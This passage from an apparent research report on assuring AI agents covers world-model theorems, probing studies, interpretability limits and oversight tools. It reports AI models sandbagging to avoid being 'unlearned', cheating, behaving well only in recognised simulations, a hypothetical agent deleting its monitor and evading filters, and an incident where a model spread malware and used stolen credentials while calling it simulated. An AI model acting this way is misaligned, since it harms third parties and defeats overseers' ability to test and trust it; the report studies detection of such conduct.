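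Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, sets out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026. Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping AI agents produce software and other systems with proofs of correctness. It moved £18 million from the cancelled part to tools for this work, and runs until the end of 2027.

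ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In an earlier American programme of this kind, verified software components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a crewed helicopter. The proofs took so much labour that the method didn't spread to larger systems, and Ammann expects AI to change that.

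The programme still includes world models for physical systems, but on a smaller scale. One team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry and built mathematical models of the industry's supply chains. Ammann also keeps the idea of a specification that limits the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, much like the guardrail in Scientist AI. She expects that as AI systems take over the proofs, most of the remaining trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions. Part of the budget goes to tools that help people review them.

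Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but he doesn't think it can replace work on the safety of AI systems themselves. A developer who offered only verified tools would lose to competitors with generally capable AI. Proofs about an operating system can limit what an agent is able to break into, but they don't predict what it will do with the access its users give it.

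## Reading out the world model inside a trained network

An agent that performs well in a complicated environment may have learned a model of it during training. If so, engineers could recover that model instead of writing one. They could infer it from the agent's choices, or decode it from the activations, the numbers a network computes while it runs. Both methods require the network to contain a coherent model, and the evidence on whether networks do is mixed.

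According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers use "world model" for many things, and even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. The main argument that capable agents contain a world model uses the stricter definition from the start of this report, an estimate of the transition probabilities P(*s′* | *s*, *a*).

### Inferring probabilities from choices

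*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that no agent can be good at a wide range of multi-step goals without having learned how its environment works. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and follows a deterministic policy, meaning that it always makes the same choice given the same goal and history.

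A goal here is a series of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such series. The agent has to be competent at every goal with up to *n* sub-goals in a row, meaning that its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best any policy could achieve. An agent with δ = 0.1 succeeds at least 90% as often as an optimal one.

The proof consists of a procedure that works out the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot stands in the hall in front of a doorway with a raised sill. When it drives at the doorway, it gets into the kitchen with probability 0.7 and otherwise stays in the hall. An assessor who doesn't know this number tells the robot to make ten attempts, returning to the hall after each success. The robot also has to predict the result. It turns left first if it is going for "at most *r* successes"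 and right if it is going for "more than *r*", and it achieves its goal only if the prediction comes true. Its best choice depends on the odds:

| *r* | Chance of at most *r* successes | Chance of more than *r* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | more than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most 8 |

An optimal robot switches sides at *r* = 7. With ten attempts, this means that the probability of crossing the sill is between about 0.64 and 0.74. The assessor can infer this from the robot's first move for each value of *r*, without watching any crossings. An imperfect robot's choices also reveal the probability. At *r* = 7, the worse choice succeeds only 62% as often as the better one, so a robot with δ below 0.38 can't choose it.

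In general, if *P* is the true probability and *P̂* the estimate, the error is limited by

```
| P̂ − P |  ≤  √( 2 P (1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

For *P* = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 when *n* is 100 and 0.02 when *n* is 1,000. This maximum error shrinks to zero as *n* grows for any δ below 1, so even a mediocre agent must contain an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals.

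The bound is much less helpful for rare events. If the robot tips over once in a thousand attempts, the bound on the error at *n* = 1,000 and δ = 0.1 is 0.0015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the estimate could be zero. To guarantee an error below half the true probability, the agent would have to be competent at goals with nearly 9,000 sub-goals in a row.

### From the theorem to a real agent

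Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of their agents failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents mastered longer goals.

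They see this as good news for proposals like guaranteed safe AI. Agents may soon operate in environments that people can't model, but a more capable agent would yield a more accurate model of them.

Applying the procedure to a real agent would be difficult. It needs a list of states, and the number of goals grows with *n*, the number of actions and the square of the number of states. For the 20-state environment at *n* = 50, that is on the order of 50 × 5 × 20² = 100,000 goals. The competence requirement is also hard to check because it compares the agent with the best possible policy, and calculating that policy's performance normally requires the probabilities the assessor is trying to find. An assessor with an accurate simulator could measure those probabilities more simply by running it. The procedure is most attractive when the agent has learned from experience that nobody else can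 reproduce.

Assuming that every state stays reachable is a particular problem for safety, because serious harm is often irreversible. The robot could return to the hall after each attempt, but an agent that deletes the only copy of an experiment can't undo the deletion and try again. A model recovered from the agent may also share its blind spots, so it hardly meets Wang, Zhang and colleagues' condition that an evaluator be independent.

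Richens and colleagues make clear that the theorem also does not show that the agent uses a model to plan. A huge table listing the right move for every goal would satisfy the theorem too, since an assessor could work out the same probabilities from the table.

### Average performance and hidden information

Real agents make random choices, do badly at some tasks and see only part of their surroundings. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, extends the result to such agents and requires only that they do well on average. If *qᵣ* is the probability that the agent chooses "at most *r*", the estimate is

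```
P̂ = ( (1 − q₀) + (1 − q₁) + … + (1 − qₙ) − ½ ) / n
```

The optimal robot chooses "more than *r*" for the seven values of *r* from 0 to 6 and for none above 6, so the estimate is (7 − ½) / 10 = 0.65. The true value is 0.7.

The guarantee is weaker than the original one. Nayebi's limit on the average error includes a term at least as large as the agent's average shortfall, however long the goals are. An agent can also have a low average shortfall and still fail completely on a few transition probabilities. The 20-state environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 of these probabilities, and an agent with an average shortfall of 2% could choose wrongly on every question about 40 of them, which might include the ones that matter for safety.

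If the agent can't see the full state, different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations, and its choices may not reveal which mechanism is at work. Nayebi therefore examines what the agent must be able to predict about its future observations. The agent bets on whether an outcome will follow a given series of actions. A yes-or-no bet reveals only whether the probability is above or below 50%. The assessor learns more by offering the agent a choice between this bet and a lottery with known odds, then repeating the offer with better and better lotteries. The point at which the agent switches to the lottery reveals the probability. The root-mean-square error in this estimate is at most 0.15 with ten lotteries and an average shortfall of 1%. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also extends the theorem to agents that can't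 see the full state.

Nayebi also proves that even perfect transition probabilities don't generally determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications to cover such questions, which a recovered model wouldn't be enough to answer.

These theorems apply only to what the agent's goals test. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover anything about the transition probabilities from an agent that is optimal only at one-step goals. Nayebi (2026), in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, gives the example of a thermostat, which controls temperature without predicting anything.

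### Decoding the state from activations

Researchers with access to a network's activations can look for a world model in them. In 2023 Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on transcripts of the board game Othello. The transcripts list the squares where the players placed their discs but don't show the board. The network, Othello-GPT, learned to predict legal moves, and the researchers wanted to know whether its activations also represented the state of the board.

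Researchers trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the board from Othello-GPT's activations during many games, then tested it on new games. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers change the activations until the probe predicts a different board, perhaps with one disc flipped, and check whether the network now predicts moves that are legal on the altered board. Othello-GPT's predictions did change in this way.

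The method has limits even when the intervention works. Richens and colleagues note that most such studies recover the state but not the rules by which it changes. Michaud and colleagues' programs, described earlier, do capture the rules, but only for tiny networks. Training the probe also requires examples labelled with the right answer, so it can be unclear whether the network contains the model or the probe has learned it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution about what to conclude from the mere presence of information.

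Richens and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2025 that found signs of planning in agents trained without an explicit model. More recently, a group of researchers probed GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning language model, as it navigated mazes of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells. The agent saw the whole maze as text and chose one move at a time. A two-layer probe classified about 70% of the cells correctly, compared with 39% for a linear probe. The two-layer probe tended to place the agent and the goal near their true positions but rarely detected walls. After the agent had reasoned about its move, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, while another probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 40% to 54%.

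Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 58% would have been optimal on the decoded map. The researchers take this as a sign that the agent often acts sensibly on a wrong picture of the maze. But the decoded maps contain few walls, and without walls any move towards the goal is optimal. An agent that heads for the goal and ignores walls would produce much the same pattern, which weakens the evidence. Intervening on the activations could help separate the two explanations, but the researchers left this to future work.

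The agent also sometimes went for keys it didn't need. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. In mazes with a key but no door, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short, it took the one with the key 67% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model learned to associate keys with goals from video games in its training data. GPT-4.1-mini also picked up a key it didn't need in Bramblett and colleagues' tests. A perfect model of the maze wouldn't predict this behaviour, because the behaviour comes from the agent's policy.

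### A good navigator with an incoherent map

Checking whether a network's next move is legal can be a very weak test. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of all states.

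Their own test uses the same principle as L\*. Two histories that lead to the same state must allow the same continuations, and two that lead to different states must differ in at least one continuation. They applied the test to transformers trained on routes between the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan. Their map of Manhattan had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and the turns in between. One network learned from shortest routes, another from the shortest routes after street lengths were randomly altered, and a third from random walks.

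| Training routes | Next turn legal | Location decoded by probe | Same state treated alike | Different states told apart | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | about 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

Although the first two columns of results suggest that all three networks had learned the map, the first two networks rarely allowed the same continuations from two routes that led to the same intersection with the same destination ahead. They also missed most of the continuations that distinguish one state from another. The last column shows the practical effect of these failures when the researchers replaced the network's choice at each turn with a random legal one 10% of the time. The first two networks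 then almost never completed a valid route.

The researchers also reconstructed the street map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk network's routes. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. When the researchers added errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate, the map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors don't explain the flaws in the network's map.

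Othello-GPT did well on the new test when trained on synthetic games but badly when trained on championship games. The two versions had scored about equally on earlier tests. The researchers also gave eight language models puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but it treated equivalent sets of clues alike only 21% of the time. The other models ranged from 8% to 53%, and models that solved more puzzles weren't reliably more consistent. GPT-3.5, for example, solved fewer puzzles than GPT-4 but treated equivalent sets of clues alike 33% of the time.

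These findings don't refute the theorem of Richens and colleagues. A navigator that gets lost after a few detours isn't competent at a wide range of goals, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The random-walk network is harder to reconcile with the theorem, because it coped with detours and still produced impossible streets. However, reaching a destination by any valid route is an easy goal that doesn't test most of the streets. The difference between the networks fits Nayebi's account, because random walks require more knowledge of the city than shortest routes do, and the network trained on them learned more of it. An assessor can't tell from ordinary success rates which kind of network they are testing.

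### Planets without gravity

A network can also predict accurately without having learned the law behind its data. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by a force that depends on mass and distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems and tested whether it had learned Newton's law as well as the orbits. It predicted the planets' positions nearly perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit).

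The researchers then retrained the network on a small amount of data for a new task, predicting the force on each planet. A network that had learned Newton's law should do this easily, but the transformer did poorly. They also searched for the formula that best described its predictions. The true law is *F* ∝ *m₁m₂*/*r²*. For one sample of solar systems, the search returned *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m₁*)), which doesn't include the distance. The search returned a different wrong formula for each of the five samples. A simple method with access to the true state recovered Newton's law every time.

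In a similar test on Othello, the retrained network often reconstructed a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. The network was originally trained only to predict the next move, and it tended to treat boards with the same legal next moves as the same board.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the orbit failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with unrelated starting codes, so the network had to learn which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training, which kept small errors from building up. When their network received the last 100 positions, it encoded the shape of each ellipse almost perfectly, in line with Kepler's description of orbits. When it received only the last two, a probe could read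 off the gravitational force with an R² of 0.999, up from about 0.9.

A standard transformer can therefore learn something close to Newton's law. But Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew Newton's law needs only two, and they knew which quantities to probe for. An assessor studying an unfamiliar environment would know neither. Choosing the most accurate network wouldn't help, because the Keplerian networks predicted orbits better. The researchers also relied on probes and didn't test whether the network could apply the force to a new task.

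Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's path and the size of the force at 10 of its 450 points, without saying that the numbers were forces, and had it predict the numbers at the other points. Most of the predictions were poor, even though the models had certainly been trained on text about gravity. Because the experiment covered only five solar systems and all three models are far behind current ones, it is weak evidence about today's agents, especially those that can write code to fit a formula.

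### When looking inside helps

An assessor who only wants to predict an agent's decisions may need just the rule behind them, not the agent's world model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools that look inside a network help find such a rule.

The experiment used 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, trained to make yes-or-no decisions according to a hidden decision tree. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy, based on ten facts such as the level of oversight and whether logging is on. The tree uses between one and four of these facts. Some copies learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanation. GPT-5.1 then received ten of a copy's decisions, in most cases together with the output of one tool, and had to work out the rule behind them. GPT-4.1 applied this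 rule to 90 new cases. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation learned | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
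| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the explanation was truthful, asking for it worked best. Otherwise, the only tools that reliably helped were gradients, which measure how strongly each input affects the answer, and relevance patching, a refinement of the same idea. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features with readable labels, and circuit tracing, which maps how such features influence each other, were no better than the ten decisions alone. Zhong and colleagues examined several of the tools to find out why. Scores from gradients and relevance patching depended largely on whether a fact mattered for the decision, while scores from most of the others depended more on which fact it was or showed no clear pattern.

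Relevance patching was much better at showing which facts mattered than at revealing the exact rule. Without explanations, it raised the score for identifying the right facts from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100. But for trees that used four facts, accuracy on new cases was only 61%, compared with 57% without any tool. An AI research agent then tried to improve on these methods, running 78 experiments over about 25 hours, and gained only another one or two percentage points.

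The researchers also tried a simple program that knew the rules were decision trees and took a majority vote among trees that fitted the ten decisions. It scored between 76% and 79% without looking inside the network, so knowing the form of the rule helped almost as much as the best tool did. Someone assessing a real agent wouldn't have that knowledge, and the agent's rules are unlikely to be so tidy. However, the ten cases were random, and an assessor who chose them carefully, as PCML does, would probably learn more from behaviour alone. A later section covers what theory predicts about the value of access to the network's internals.

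### Testing for a single model

Most of these studies used small networks or older language models, so they don't settle whether a highly capable agent has one coherent world model. Researchers could get much better evidence by applying the same methods to highly capable agents in an environment with known rules, such as a software sandbox.

An experimenter could estimate the same transition probability from two unrelated sets of goals. If the robot's choices on cleaning tasks imply a 0.7 chance of crossing the sill and its choices on delivery tasks imply 0.4, and the error limits can't account for the gap, the robot doesn't use the same model for both. The orbit transformer failed a test of this kind when it produced a different force law for each sample.

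Researchers could also bring an agent to the same sandbox state by different routes and compare what it does next. The comparison only works if the agent can see everything relevant; otherwise, its history may give it a good reason to act differently. If they have access to the activations, they could edit one fact there, such as whether a file has a backup, and check every decision that depends on it. If the agent becomes more careful about deleting the file but still reports that a backup exists, it probably stores the fact in more than one place.

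Failing such a test would be more informative than passing it, since an agent might be consistent in common situations but rely on separate habits in rare ones. If an agent uses a patchwork of models, a model recovered from one type of goal may be wrong for another, and the assessor would have to repeat the work for each type. In that case, it might be simpler to learn a capability model from the outside, which doesn't depend on what the network contains.

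## The case for other kinds of assurance

A capability model learned from the outside only approximates the agent. Several researchers doubt that safety decisions should rest on such an approximation, and they look for other kinds of assurance.

### Explanations that must be wrong

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a readable model that imitates a black box can't match it everywhere, because if it did, people could use the readable model and discard the black box. Users of the imitation don't know where it is wrong. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, so nobody can tell whether to trust a particular explanation or the black box behind it.

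The argument is even stronger for an agent. Suppose a small model of a cleaning robot's policy picks the same action as the robot in 95% of 10,000 recorded decisions, and the robot drives towards a staircase in 20 of those decisions. The 500 disagreements could include all 20, in which case the model would miss all the dangerous driving. Another model with the same score might predict all 20 correctly and get 500 harmless choices wrong. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) traces the habit of accepting such scores to the field's origins in low-stakes tasks like reading handwriting, and warns that even one error could be too many in a high-stakes decision.

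Disagreements add up over a long run, as errors do. To guarantee at most a 1% chance of any disagreement in 50 decisions, the model would have to agree with the robot on 99.98% of decisions.

A model can also predict a system's outputs well while relying on different factors from the system itself. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model can use race to predict a score that doesn't depend on it. Rudin prefers to call such models "summaries of predictions".

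Her alternative is to make the deployed system itself readable. One algorithm produced a model made up of three rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, the model was about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain an error.

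Rudin also rejects the common belief that readable models have to be less accurate. In her work predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results exposed false assumptions about the data, and correcting those led to significant improvements. She concedes that readable models take more expertise and computing time to build. For some high-stakes decisions, she suggests banning black boxes wherever an equally accurate readable model exists, or at least requiring disclosure of how accurate the readable models are.

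Advocates of symbolic models can agree with Rudin where an extracted policy performs well enough to replace the network. But her evidence comes mostly from tables of data with meaningful columns, and nobody has a set of readable rules that can repair software. Her ban would therefore leave language-model agents in use, and someone would still have to assess them.

Her claim that explanations must be wrong also doesn't quite apply to capability models. A model could give the exact odds of a flat battery and still not replace the robot, because it can't clean a hall. Some errors also matter less than others. A model that is complete but not sound is wrong about the agent, but its "safe" verdicts still hold. The mistake about COMPAS arose from records in which race, age and criminal history vary together, whereas an assessor who chooses the agent's starting state can vary one fact at a time.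 Part of her objection is still serious, because an assessor has to show that the model omits no dangerous outcome, and an agreement score can't show that.

### Finding nothing

Some researchers hope to find what behavioural tests miss by looking inside the network. A deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear, but faking its own internal processing should be much harder. Nanda (2025) leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies network internals, but in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* he explains why he no longer expects this approach to provide reliable safeguards. Researchers can find evidence of deception in a network, but proving that there is none is extremely hard, because they might have missed it. Nobody knows whether understanding 90%, 99% or even 99.99% of the network would be enough.

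A positive test result can be much more informative than a negative one. Suppose one agent in ten is deceptive, and a test detects 60% of deceptive agents and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. A positive result raises the probability of deception from 10% to 87%, while a negative result lowers it only to 4.3%. If deceptive agents hide so well that the test detects just 10% of them, a negative result leaves the probability at 9.2%. An assessor who doesn't know the detection rate can't tell how reassuring a negative result should be.

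In the comments on Nanda's post, one reader proposed running only the 99.9% of the network that people understand, which amounts to applying Rudin's remedy to a language model. Another replied that existing explanations account for at most 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of networks they cover. Another worry was that thousands of rules might each make sense but combine into something harmful.

Nanda doesn't think behavioural tests are reliable either. He wants developers to combine many imperfect methods that fail in different ways. They could ask several copies of a model the same questions and look for inconsistencies, or edit a model's written reasoning so that it appears to have concluded that nobody is testing it. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says his team has stopped trying to understand networks completely, in favour of work that it can validate on current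 models.

Symbolic models of behaviour avoid part of this problem. A model with five true-or-false facts and ten capabilities has at most 32 × 10 = 320 combinations of state and capability, and an assessor can list which of them the agent has faced. The assessor can then measure how much people understand, at least in the model's own terms. A model checker can also prove that no behaviour in the model is harmful, which nobody can do for a large network.

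However, such a proof assumes that the model is accurate, and a deceptive agent can make that assumption false. If an agent behaves well whenever it recognises a simulator, PCML will learn a model that shows only good behaviour, because every query takes place in a simulator. Evidence from inside the network could help, since it doesn't depend on the agent misbehaving during the test.

### Training one AI system to answer questions about another

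In *Foundation Models for Oversight* (2026), Jacob Steinhardt of the research organisation Transluce proposes training a large neural network, the oversight assistant, on the results of a vast number of experiments on another AI system, the subject. The assistant would be as opaque as the subject, but people could read and rerun the experiments behind its answers.

Each experiment is a short Python program. It can change the subject's prompt, alter its activations or retrain it, and then record what the subject does. Steinhardt calls these programs "Pythonic world models", with the subject in the role of the world. One of them tests for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability:

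1. The program receives a description of a type of task, and a language model writes 20 tasks that fit it.
2. The subject attempts each task twice, once with a label announcing a safety evaluation and once without.
3. Another language model grades every reply from 0 to 10.
4. The program reports whether the average grade is more than 1.5 points higher without the label.

It is easy to run this program on a given type of task. An overseer needs the reverse, which is to find the types of task that produce such a gap. Bayes' rule connects the two:

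```
P(task type | gap > 1.5)  ∝  P(task type) × P(gap > 1.5 | task type)
```

The assistant can learn to do this through next-word prediction, the usual way of training a language model. The program first prints whether the gap exceeds 1.5, then the type of task, so the assistant has to infer the task from the result to predict the text.

Transluce plans to create about 100,000 programs from experiments in research papers and run each on about 10,000 inputs. It doesn't matter if a program misinterprets the paper, because the recorded result still shows what the subject did. The choice of inputs matters more, because it determines P(task type), and an unnatural choice would distort the assistant's answers.

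For rare behaviours, a second stage uses reinforcement learning. The assistant proposes a distribution *q* over prompts and responses that might show the behaviour, and receives a reward:

```
reward = average over q of
         [ log P(prompt) + log P(response | prompt)
           − log q(prompt, response) + λ × grade ]
```

The first term favours natural prompts, and the second favours responses the subject would really give. Subtracting log *q* rewards variety. The grade, weighted by λ, measures how well the response shows the behaviour. In an imagined example, the assistant looks for cases where the subject spontaneously switches languages. Prompts that request a switch score badly, because compliance isn't spontaneous, while questions about a word like the Portuguese "saudade" do better.

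Steinhardt presented the first results in a September 2026 talk, *Oversight Foundation Models*. They include assistants with up to 1.1 trillion parameters, as well as scaling laws that relate the scale of training to performance on hard tasks such as eliciting a particular behaviour.

People can check some of the assistant's findings without trusting it. If it names a type of task on which the subject sandbags, they can read the program, generate new tasks and test the subject again, much as they can check a certificate from an untrustworthy source. Repeating the test is important because a search over many types of task will turn up flukes. If grades have a standard deviation of 2 points and vary independently, a gap above 1.5 points arises by chance about 0.9% of the time. Among 10,000 harmless types of task, that produces around 90 false findings, and a repeat with new tasks would leave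 about one.

Rerunning the program doesn't show that it measures the right thing. A subject that recognises tests without the label would sandbag both times, so the gap would be close to zero. Transluce plans to have people rate how accurately the assistant turns questions into programs, but it aims for accuracy on "the majority of questions", a low target for safety work. If the assistant reports that no such tasks exist, there is nothing to rerun, and Nanda's objection applies in full. A commenter on *Oversight Assistants*, an essay on the same idea, adds that a powerful subject could learn to deceive its overseer. Using the overseer only for audits would give the subject fewer chances to learn this but make the overseer less useful.

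Assessors can use a symbolic model to get a negative answer with a stated scope, such as "none of these 320 combinations leads to a flat battery away from the charger". They can also check the model against a new specification without running the agent again. However, its vocabulary is fixed, so someone must define the relevant predicates before assessors can use it to check, for example, whether the subject treats journalists differently from engineers. A Python program can test for this by describing the difference to a grader in plain English.

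An assessor could also combine the two by writing a program that compares a capability model's predictions with the agent's behaviour, and having the assistant search for starting states where they differ. The assessor could then use every confirmed difference to correct the capability model.

### Investigating single incidents

Assessors can also learn from harm that has already happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites aviation and healthcare as fields where formal reporting systems collect data on accidents and near misses. Investigators of AI agents have an advantage over those who study plane crashes, because they may be able to restart the agent from its state just before the incident, change one thing and watch what it does.

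*If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls this work "model forensics" and explains why the cause of an incident matters. Suppose an agent deletes the code that monitors it. A filter that blocks destructive commands may be enough if the agent was only trying to make a program faster, but an agent that intended to escape monitoring will look for a way around the filter. To rerun the incident, investigators need at least the full message history and a copy of the files as they were at the time. Even these may not be enough if the agent was using live websites.

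In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues asked the language model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. The company's files revealed that its main client was using the product for mass surveillance in Myanmar, and in 65% of runs the model raised concerns in the email. When the researchers replaced the surveillance material with mundane text, the model never raised concerns. Removing only the ethically troubling content cut the rate to 35%, a drop roughly three times as large as that from any other single change. Yet when the model had to justify its edits, it mentioned protecting investors and obeying the law more often than ethics, so its stated reasons were a poor guide to what had affected its behavior.

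In another test, DeepSeek R1 read that it would be "unlearned" instead of deployed if it scored above 50% in mathematics, and it deliberately did badly in 60.5% of runs. The rate fell to 4.2% after the researchers clarified what the user wanted. They concluded that R1 had mistaken the document for an instruction to underperform, although its behavior had looked like self-preservation.

These experiments can also mislead:

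| Change to the environment | Result | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence tells R1 that the test should measure its full ability | Still sandbags in 34.9% of runs | R1 often argues its way around the sentence |
| A number-guessing test becomes a casual game | Cheating falls from 76.8% to 56.5% | The game also encourages the model to look for a hidden trick |
| The surveillance company moves from Myanmar to Sweden | Concerns fall from 65% to 59% | After removal of stronger motives, the same change cuts them from 19% to 3% |

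In 2026 Anthropic applied the method to incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything was simulated, and Anthropic at first accepted this explanation.

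The reruns cast doubt on it. When investigators edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a company that it recognised as real, but it did so much less often when the investigators added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model had stopped by itself when it realised that its target was real, but it continued the attack in most of its reruns.

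Anthropic's pre-release tests hadn't predicted any of this, because none combined mixed signals about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about inferring what they would do in a real one.

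A symbolic model could extend an investigation from one incident to many situations. PCML tests whole states, so it could detect that the company's location matters only when stronger motives are absent. But each additional true-or-false fact doubles the number of states. Six facts give 64 states, and 25 attempts in each would take 1,600 runs for a single capability.

The assessor would also need to know which facts to include, and investigations are a good way to find out. After these incidents, obvious predicates to include would be whether the target is real, whether anyone has authorised the attack, and whether the task has a permitted solution. These have only eight combinations, so the assessor could test them all before the next release.

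## How far a finite number of tests can vouch for a model

Even if an assessor tests an agent in every combination of facts that seems relevant, a few runs of each can miss a rare outcome. Choosing better queries helps the assessor reach the right states, but it doesn't reduce the number of runs needed in each one.

### Rare outcomes

PCML runs each query 25 times. If an outcome has a 1% probability, the chance that 25 independent runs all miss it is 0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.78. An assessor needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing that outcome at least once, or 2,995 runs if its probability is 0.1%.

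Some states get fewer than 25 attempts because the same query can lead the agent to different states in different runs. If a state gets only six attempts, the probability of never seeing an outcome that occurs 1% of the time is 0.94, and the probability of never seeing one that occurs 10% of the time is 0.53.

Suppose the robot in the earlier worked example also falls down the stairs in 1% of its attempts to clean the hall, and the vocabulary includes a predicate for this. The chance that none of its 50 attempts with a charged battery includes a fall is about 0.61. If none does, neither PCML's pessimistic model nor its optimistic model would contain the fall, because both take their outcomes from recorded attempts. The two models would still agree, because they differ only in untested states.

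The falling robot is therefore a counterexample to Theorem 5 as Bramblett and colleagues state it, because the two models agree but are both wrong. Theorem 3 and the proof of Theorem 5 rule out such cases by assuming that PCML has already seen everything the agent can do. An assessor can't confirm that assumption without already knowing the true model.

PCML's stopping rule doesn't solve the problem either. PCML stops after 20 uninformative queries in a row or after 500 runs. If all 500 runs tested the same capability in the same state, the chance of missing an outcome that occurs 1% of the time would be less than 1%. But PCML spreads its runs over many states, so the chance of missing such an outcome in any one state is higher.

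Rare outcomes also cause errors when PCML finds them. Suppose the robot is equally likely to fall with the light on and with the light off, and PCML makes 25 attempts in each state. There is a 35% chance that falls occur in exactly one state. PCML would then put the states in separate groups because their sets of observed effects differ, and the model would wrongly imply that the robot can fall only when the light is on, or only when it is off.

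### Many environments

A manufacturer may want to vouch for a robot in a thousand different homes. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) work out how many tests such a claim requires. The assessor has to estimate the system's average error in each of *m* environments, with all *m* estimates within ε of the true values.

If nothing connects the environments, the assessor needs on the order of *m*/ε² tests. For 1,000 homes and ε = 0.05, that is 1,000 / 0.05² = 400,000, up to a constant factor. In the proof, each home presents one situation found nowhere else, and a separate coin toss for each home decides whether the robot fails there with probability ½ + 2ε or ½ − 2ε, so results from 999 homes don't help with the last one. Telling the two probabilities apart in one home takes on the order of 1/ε² tests. If the total is far below *m*/ε², at least one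 home gets too few. Finding only the error rate in the worst home is no easier, because any home could be the worst.

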